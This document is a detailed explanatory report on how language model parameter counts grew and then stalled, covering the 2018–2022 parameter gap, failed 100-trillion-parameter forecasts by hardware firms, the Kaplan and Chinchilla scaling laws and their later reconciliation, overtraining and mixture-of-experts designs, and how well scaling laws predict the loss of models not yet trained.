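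"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" (2022) reports that model size grew by a factor of ten million from 1950 to 2018, and by another factor of 100,000 over the next four years. It describes this as the growth of language models, but its trend lines also include systems for vision, games and other tasks.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
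| 1952–2018 | 109 | about 3.3 years | 62% |
| 2018–2022, all models | 129 | about 4 months | 31% |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 8 months | 25% |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | no trend | 0% |

The five orders of magnitude run from about 30 million parameters in 2018 to 2 trillion in the largest model of 2022. The line fitted to those years rises only about 4,000-fold, because it follows the middle of the data. In a shorter summary of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues give four orders of magnitude, which is closer to the fitted line's growth.

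The last two rows divide the recent models into two groups because very few had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues call this the "parameter gap". To test whether it arose by chance, they simulated 10,000 sets of models scattered randomly around a steady trend and measured the widest gap in each. They estimated that the probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000. Most of the models above the gap were language models, and for language models alone the probability was 2 percent, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

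One possible cause was computer memory. A single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Training anything larger meant rewriting a lot of code to run across several machines, and a developer who had done that work might as well build a much bigger model. But the practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted did not mention this as a major factor.

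They found more support for an explanation based on competition. GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, and developers who wanted to beat it at generating text mostly built very large models too. Most of the smaller models did something else, such as recognising speech or generating Arabic. An earlier jump of the same size, by a system called Word2vec, left no gap, which weakens this explanation.

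The split matters more to forecasters than its cause, because extending a single line through all the models of 2018 to 2022 gives a doubling every four months, while the largest models, which people were trying to forecast, had stopped growing as a group. Villalobos and colleagues warned that dividing so few models into groups risked finding patterns in noise, but they still concluded that the large models showed no sign of growth.

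### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

The best-known language models of the period show the same slowdown. In this table, "dense" means that a model uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | dense |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | dense |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | dense |
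| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | mixture of experts |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 billion | dense |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | dense |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion (reported) | mixture of experts (reported) |

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or design. Analysts commonly use a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, as Erdil (2024) does in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, but it comes from unofficial reports.

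The doubling time depends on which of these models one compares:

| Comparison | Mixtures of experts included | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | no | 1,500 times | 23 | 2.2 months |
| GPT-3 to PaLM | no | 3.1 times | 23 | 14 months |
| GPT-1 to PaLM | no | 4,600 times | 46 | 3.8 months |
| GPT-1 to Switch Transformer | yes | 14,000 times | 31 | 2.3 months |
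| Switch Transformer to GPT-4 | yes | 1.1 times | 26 | almost no growth |
| GPT-1 to GPT-4 | yes | 15,000 times | 57 | 4.1 months |

Dense models grew 1,500-fold in the 23 months before GPT-3 and only threefold in the 23 months after it. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts from January 2021, falls almost exactly on the earlier trend line, so including such models seems to extend the fast period to that date. However, it continued the trend in total parameters but not in active ones, because it sends each token to only one expert in each expert layer.

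Some mixtures of experts were larger still. *M6-10T* (2021) describes a model with 10 trillion parameters, more than five times GPT-4's reported size. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained it in 10 days on 512 GPUs, saving time by first training a version whose layers shared one set of parameters and then giving each layer its own copy. If M6-10T counts as the record holder, model sizes doubled every 2.4 months until October 2021. But GPT-3's training used at least 100 times as much compute per parameter, so the two parameter counts are weak evidence of which model was more capable.

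### Forecasts of 100 trillion and more

The boldest forecasts came from companies that sold AI hardware.

| Company | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | April 2021 | Models of several trillion parameters by 2022 | M6-10T passed this in October 2021, but no dense model did |
| NVIDIA | April 2021 | Models of more than 100 trillion by 2023 | 56 times GPT-4's reported size and 185 times PaLM's |
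| Cerebras | August 2021 | About 100 trillion for GPT-4 | 56 times too high |
| Graphcore | March 2022 | A machine for 500-trillion-parameter models by 2024 | Graphcore never delivered it |

Jensen Huang made both of NVIDIA's forecasts in a speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12* (2021), where he also said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. The slides from NVIDIA (2021) plot seven dense models, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3, and the growth between those two matches that rate. But GPT-3 was almost a year old by the day of the speech. If the trend had continued, a dense model of about 3.7 trillion parameters would have existed by then, and nothing close to that did. The same rate would have given nearly 1,000 trillion parameters by the start of 2023, so Huang's figure was lower than the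 trend implied.

Huang's estimate of training time in the same speech gave reason to doubt the forecast. He said a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, NVIDIA's own supercomputer. On the same data, a dense model 100 times larger would take 25 to 33 years. Finishing in four months would require 75 to 100 machines like Selene, each made up of four NVIDIA SuperPODs. At the $60 million Huang quoted for a full SuperPOD, the hardware would cost about $20 billion. Faster chips would have reduced that cost by 2023, but a model of that size would also have needed more data.

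Huang's forecast missed by a factor of 56, or 5.8 doublings. If parameter counts had kept doubling every 2.5 months, they would have reached his figure little more than a year late. But by the end of 2026, no developer had reported a finished language model anywhere near 100 trillion parameters.

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told *Wired* magazine, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years. The same month, Cerebras announced that a cluster of its machines could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters (VentureBeat, 2021), so it had a commercial interest in Feldman's figure. The Decoder, a news site, reported a lower limit of 24 trillion for the company's next machine.

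In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, the newsletter's writer accepts part of the blame for spreading Feldman's remark, having repeated it in September 2021 as a plain statement that GPT-4 "will have" 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the figure soon afterwards at an online meeting, but charts showing GPT-4 as a giant circle beside a tiny GPT-3 later reached millions of people. In January 2023 Altman called the claim "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. The many posts that repeated the number went back to one remark by someone outside OpenAI, so they were not independent forecasts.

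In 2022 the British chip company Graphcore announced a planned machine rather than extrapolating a trend. *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer* (Toon and Knowles, 2022) described a computer with up to 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of more than 10 exaflops (10^19 operations a second), priced at about $120 million. That memory could store 500 trillion parameters at eight bytes each, but standard training methods need about sixteen bytes per parameter. Speed would have been a bigger obstacle. Training a dense model of that size on 300 billion tokens, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, takes 9 × 10^26 operations, or nearly three years at 10 exaflops. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, the year the machine was due.

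The February 2021 blog post *Moore's Law, but on Spice* calculates that tenfold growth every three months would lead to 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of that year, though its author doubted this would happen. The rate fits the step from Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG to GPT-3, but the next tenfold step, to the Switch Transformer, had already taken eight months.

Julien Simon wrote in *Large Language Models*, an October 2021 Hugging Face post, that language models had been growing tenfold every year and that this was starting to look like "another Moore's Law". He meant the comparison as a warning about rising costs and diminishing returns. Extending the tenfold annual growth from Megatron-Turing's 530 billion parameters gives 14 trillion by March 2023, nearly eight times GPT-4's reported size.

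Growth in parameter counts differs from Moore's law in its cost. Chip makers could sell twice as many transistors every two years because each one became cheaper. Simon put the hardware for a model like Megatron-Turing at close to $100 million. If models grow tenfold a year while computing per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, spending has to rise 6.7-fold a year even if the amount of training data stays the same. After two years the hardware would cost about $4.5 billion.

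A month after GPT-4's release, Altman said that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that developers would improve them in other ways (Meyer 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). Erdil estimates that leading models did shrink over the following year and a half, although larger ones later returned.

### The comparison with the brain

One hundred trillion is also a common estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain. A synapse is a connection between two nerve cells, and learning changes its strength. Most parameters also set the strength of a connection, so comparing the two counts is natural. Huang mentioned 125 trillion synapses straight after the forecast, and Cerebras called its 120-trillion-parameter limit "brain-scale". Toon and Knowles promised a machine that would exceed the brain's "parametric capacity".

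Lifeboat Foundation's *AI computer maker Graphcore unveils 3D chip, promises 500-trillion-parameter 'ultra-intelligence' machine* quotes Simon Knowles, Graphcore's co-founder, as saying that synapses are "very similar to the parameters" of an artificial network. But AIwire (2022) reports that Knowles also said Graphcore did not know exactly what surpassing the brain would require. Huang called the comparison "very loose", and Simon called it crude.

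The synapse count is uncertain, with some estimates as high as 1,000 trillion. A synapse also does more than store one number, since its effect depends on timing and its recent activity. Many synapses serve movement, vision and other functions that a language model doesn't need. There is no agreed way to convert synapses to parameters, and the ratio could be far from one to one.

Even an exact count of the brain's synapses would have given developers no reason to aim for that number of parameters. Under scaling laws, error falls smoothly as models grow, without a jump at any particular size. Developers choose a size based on what they can afford to train and run. GPT-4 could write working programs and pass professional exams with a reported parameter count of about 2 percent of the usual synapse estimate.

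### Did any model reach 100 trillion?

By the broadest definition, one model had reached 174 trillion parameters by 2022. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) describes software that can train a model of that size on a Chinese supercomputer, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) lists it in a table of released models, next to the Switch Transformer. But it was a demonstration of the software. According to The Decoder, the model that the researchers trained in their initial test had 1.93 trillion parameters, and they showed that the software could also handle 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. Such a demonstration needs only enough training steps to check that the system works and measure its speed, far too few to produce a useful model. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports training a much smaller model, with 423 billion parameters, on a successor system.

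Recommendation systems, which choose what to show people online, can also have very large parameter counts. In 2021, Facebook's engineers described a system for training recommendation models with up to 12 trillion parameters. Most of these are in lookup tables that hold a row of numbers for each user or product. Each prediction uses only a few rows, so adding a million users lengthens the table but adds almost no computation per prediction. Villalobos and colleagues treated the largest version of Word2vec as an outlier for a similar reason. It had about 10 billion parameters in 2014, nearly all in a table of words.

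Neither kind of system fits the trend on NVIDIA's slide, which showed fully trained dense language models. Whether they fulfil a forecast depends on its wording. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, without specifying a type of model. Users gave it a 90 percent chance, and the site resolved the question as "Yes" on 28 March 2022, eight days before the BaGuaLu researchers presented their work at a conference.

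In January 2023 Metaculus opened a narrower question with the same deadline, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023). Forecasters put the probability at 28 percent at one point and 15 percent at another. No developer had reported such a model when the deadline passed at the start of 2026.

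## Why did model builders stop putting most of their compute into parameters?

In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. OpenAI could have used GPT-3's training compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters, instead of 175 billion, on more than three times as much text, and the smaller model would probably have been slightly better. After 2022, developers made models even smaller to reduce the cost of serving millions of users. Mixture-of-experts designs have since raised total parameter counts again, but they use fairly few of those parameters for each token.

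### The case for size in 2020

A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, doubling one means halving the other. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the split that gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and found that the best number of parameters N and of tokens D grew with compute C as

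N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times larger but trains on only 1.9 times as much text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." In its fits, the part of the loss due to short training shrank quickly as training went on. The part due to small size shrank slowly, since doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 percent. The best use of a fixed amount of compute was therefore to train a larger model and stop early, with the loss still about 10 percent above what the model could eventually reach.

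Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their laws had to break down, because data growing that slowly would eventually be too little to produce the predicted loss. They put the limit at roughly a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), and thought both figures could be off by a factor of ten. Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported a training run of 3,640 petaflop-days, more than a third of the estimated limit.

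### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Train each size for several lengths of time and pick the best run at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
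| Fix nine compute budgets and vary the size within each | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fit one formula to all the final losses | 0.46 | 0.54 |

All three estimates imply that parameters and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The best ratio was around 20 tokens per parameter, and people named the result the Chinchilla law after the model DeepMind built to test it.

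The change of exponent considerably lowers forecasts of model size. If training compute doubles every six months, the best model size doubles every 8.2 months under Kaplan's law (6/0.73) and every 12 months under Chinchilla's. Over five years, it would grow 158 times under Kaplan's law and 32 times under Chinchilla's.

The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited training data.

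To find the best split of a fixed budget, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the second term falls and the third grows. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At that point, 1 percent more parameters and 1 percent more data would reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for N gives

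N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, the exponent would be exactly 0.5. It is 0.46 because β is smaller than α, so extra data reduces its term more slowly than extra parameters reduce theirs, and data needs a slightly larger share of any increase in compute.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

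| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the MMLU subjects and four of the BIG-bench tasks. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on nearly every test where Hoffmann and colleagues compared them. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, an improvement that no one would have predicted from parameter counts.

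The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla was trained with a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), more precise stored weights and a slightly different mix of text. By the rule of thumb, it also took about 17 percent more compute. Its larger training text was more likely to contain some of the test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, better controlled experiment with 10^21 FLOP, for which Kaplan's law gives a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and Chinchilla's gives 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, matching the shape and the main training settings, and the smaller model reached the lower loss.

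### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended with the rate still high, and their results looked worse than they should have.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs in all. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

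| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate in step with each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The adjustment lowered the figure to 0.73.

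Each of the three important errors mostly affected small models. The output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token, does about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained but up to 90 percent in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the optimal length of the entire training run for some small models. Small models also got only a few hundred updates because the batch size was large and fixed. These handicaps made small models need more text than they should have, so the best model size seemed to start low and then climb steeply as compute increased.

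Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause for most of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters out of their parameter counts. These parameters form a table with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song left the embeddings out of Chinchilla's formula and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

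The two explanations overlap because Kaplan's models seem to have used the same weights for the embedding and the output layer. They differ over how much the training settings contributed, but in both, Kaplan's exponent comes from measuring small models and extending the line to models a hundred times larger. In Pearce and Song's analysis, the best model size doesn't follow a single power law when embeddings are left out, though it appears to over a limited range.

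### The 2024 re-fit

Hoffmann's formula had a problem of its own. At Chinchilla's scale, its constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods gave about 20 and DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

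| | E | A | B | α | β | Exponent for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |

The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The same fault explains why they reported the exponent as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

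The error would have been expensive at larger budgets. For a trillion-parameter model, Hoffmann's first method gives 21 trillion training tokens, while the faulty formula gives 94 trillion.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up under later checks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by as much as 15 percent from those implied by the model designs it lists. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts and got about 20 each time. Multiplying every count by the same factor would change the ratio but not its trend with compute, while adding a fixed amount to every count would change the trend. Leaving out the embeddings introduces roughly the second kind of error. The ratio does depend on the data, though. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work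 by DeepSeek in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

### GPT-3's budget, split again

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the budget is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². The best size is then

N = √(3.14 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion

with about 1 trillion tokens. The other rules give these results for the same budget:

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
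|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Kaplan's law | 310–520 billion | 100–170 billion | 0.2–0.5 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 |
| Hoffmann's formula | 31 billion | 1.7 trillion | 56 |
| Re-fitted formula | 53 billion | 1.0 trillion | 19 |

The range for Kaplan's law reflects different assumptions about batch size. OpenAI built a smaller model than its own researchers' law implied, but it was still more than three times as large as the later law implied.

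The mistake did little harm to GPT-3's quality. The re-fitted formula gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3's split of compute between parameters and training data, and 1.99 for the best split. These figures are only approximate for GPT-3, because the formula was fitted to DeepMind's models and text, but such a small difference helps explain why nobody noticed the problem sooner. By the same formula, however, a model of about 41 billion parameters could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly 40 percent less training compute, and it would have cost less than a quarter as much to run.

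The two laws also give very different training requirements for the 100-trillion-parameter models that Huang and Feldman forecast in 2021. Under Kaplan's law, such a model needs 4 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, about two thousand times GPT-3's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP and 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the laws, but the forecast models appeared to need much less compute before 2022 than after.

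### The cost of serving users

The Chinchilla law minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, without counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a larger model needs more compute whenever it is used. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that smaller models make sense once this compute is included. Erdil argues that this consideration became decisive after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when demand probably far exceeded what the companies had planned for.

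Developers can make a model smaller without making it worse by training it for longer than the Chinchilla law implies, which people call overtraining. The re-fitted formula gives the price. Each model in this table has the same predicted loss as one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token served |
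|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 140 billion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 70 billion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 35 billion |

Training a model with half the parameters to the same loss takes 30 percent more compute, but halves the compute needed for every token afterwards. The savings exceed the extra training compute once users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. If the model is halved again, it takes another 66 trillion tokens of use to make up for the additional training. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough to reach the same loss.

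In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did a fuller version of this calculation that included real prices. They also concluded that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. They then trained 47 models to test overtraining, and quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. However, they found that formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimate the benefit of extra data at extreme ratios, so the last row of the table is probably too optimistic.

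Developers of small open models have gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 120-billion-parameter model. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B had 9,000 tokens per parameter. These models are meant to run cheaply, sometimes on a single computer, so they show how far overtraining can go but not how developers train their largest models. Erdil, however, points to the same effect in a bigger Llama model, which Meta kept at 70 billion parameters from version 2 to version 3 while using far more training compute.

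### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

Erdil gives three more reasons why leading models shrank after GPT-4.

One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The simplest way is for the large model to write text for the small one to learn from. The small model can then perform better than if it had trained on ordinary text, and the developer doesn't need to offer users the more expensive large model. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. If so, the largest model a company has trained may be bigger than any it sells.

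Reasoning at answer time affects cost more directly. Models such as OpenAI's o1 write out a long series of intermediate steps before they reply. In Erdil's example, a model produces ten reasoning tokens for each visible token, so it generates eleven times as much text. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table above would then save enough compute to offset its extra training after about 230 billion visible tokens instead of 2.5 trillion, ignoring the compute used to read requests. Speed also matters more. There was once little reason to generate text faster than people could read it, but users have to wait for hidden reasoning to finish.

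Developers can also spend compute on synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If that model is three times the size of the one being trained, writing a token takes two operations per parameter of the larger model, or six per parameter of the smaller one. Training on the token takes another six, so each synthetic token takes twice as much compute as a token of ordinary text. If developers discard most of what the larger model writes, each token they keep takes far more. Total compute can therefore grow several-fold while the number of parameters and the number of training tokens stay the same.

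Erdil's account is inferred from public evidence, because the companies don't explain how they choose their models' sizes. The arithmetic is good evidence that serving costs had an effect, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each cause contributed. The causes also differ in how long they last. Moving from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's could shrink models only once, and Erdil expected better hardware to favour larger models again. Partly for these reasons, Erdil forecast in 2024 that sizes would recover.

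### Why total size is growing again

In a dense model, every parameter adds to the computation needed for each token. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its best size consists of two numbers, the total parameter count and the active parameter count.

Early results on this design were discouraging. Hoffmann and colleagues cited research from 2022 in which its advantage shrank as models grew, but they noted that the experiments used a fixed number of training tokens, which might understate the benefit. In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple varied the amount of data as well. Models with a larger share of inactive experts reached a lower loss at every compute budget they tried, and they saw no sign that the advantage faded with larger budgets. As this share rose, the best total size increased and the best active size decreased.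 A model with fewer active parameters needs less compute per token, so it can train on more text within the same budget, while a larger total gives it more room to store what it learns.

Total parameters may also predict a model's quality better than active parameters, though neither count is enough by itself to choose a design. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone explain 93 percent of the variation in performance among the models tested, compared with 64 percent for active parameters.

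Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, explain why developers don't keep adding experts indefinitely, as Abnar's result, taken literally, implies they should. At Amazon, they fitted a loss formula to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only the necessary arithmetic, the best design always had the highest share of inactive parameters they allowed, 98.5 percent. But that count leaves out time lost on real hardware. Experts sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel between them, and each expert gets only a small batch of work at a time, which leaves much of a chip's speed unused.

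Sarkar and colleagues calculated that, on a cluster of four machines running for five days, designs with more than 96 percent of their parameters inactive could not finish the planned training in time. The best design for that cluster had a smaller share of inactive parameters, and its loss was 0.031 lower than the design with 98.5 percent inactive could reach on the same machines. That difference is about twice the loss GPT-3 added by splitting its compute poorly between parameters and training text, although the two figures come from different formulas and different text.

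Large models released in 2026 leave a similar share of their parameters inactive. For each token, the share is between 96 and 97 percent in both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The agreement with Amazon's small cluster may be a coincidence, because the limit depends on the number of chips and the connections between them. But if the hardware sets the limit, faster connections and more memory per package would lead developers to build models with more total parameters, even without larger training budgets.

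The 20-to-1 rule doesn't transfer easily to these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 673 tokens per active parameter, but only 21 per parameter overall. The first ratio implies that the model is heavily overtrained, while the second is almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues would have advised for a dense model.

Models with the same training loss can also differ in how well they perform particular tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that those with fewer active parameters did worse at reading comprehension, though not on tests of common sense or world knowledge. They suspect that tasks like reading comprehension need more computation per token than a very sparse model performs. Writing out intermediate steps helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Reasoning at answer time may therefore make up for some of what a model loses by having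 few active parameters, though it requires generating more tokens.

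## How well do scaling laws predict models not yet trained?

Scaling laws have closely predicted the final loss of large models, with published errors usually between 0.2 and 1.3 percent. However, a 1 percent error in loss can correspond to nearly a twofold difference in compute. Forecasts of test scores have a more mixed record. OpenAI and Meta reported good forecasts for the benchmarks they chose, but a later review found that only 18 of 46 tests improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

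### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, without using any early results from the run. As its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula. They measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and published a chart, but gave no figure for the error.

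A second forecast covered HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Here the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other groups came out almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

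A sudden new ability would have been most visible on the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The formula works only when the pass rate is above zero, and small models may fail a hard problem on every attempt. More attempts make low pass rates measurable. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will usually fail all of 100 tries, but will succeed about ten times in 10,000. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar formula and treats the number of attempts as a way to make pass rates more predictable.

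Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of Llama 3's largest model and to forecast its test scores. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with up to 10^22 FLOP each, then extended the trend to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3,800 times as much. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures are close because Meta followed its scaling law. Meta did not train other sizes at that budget, so the match does not show that the law was right.

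The forecast of test scores had two steps. The first used compute to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, and the second used an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score. For the second step, Meta added data from its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these had used about a forty-fifth of the new model's compute, so this step extrapolated much less far than the first. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly too low, though Meta again didn't say by how much. The finished model scored 96.9 percent after further training, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a sizeable error in the first step would have changed the predicted score very little.

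### How good is a 1 percent error?

Some later forecasts are easier to check because the forecasters announced them before the run or published the error. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from an open research project, reports a forecast registered in advance for a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The forecast was based on runs that used about 300 times less compute, and it came within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss.

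In spring 2026 the same project preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion total parameters and 16 billion active. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the model achieved a lower loss, which is a better result for the developers but still a forecasting error.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for models that analyse particle collisions. Researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and then trained five more models. Its predictions for those five were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most.

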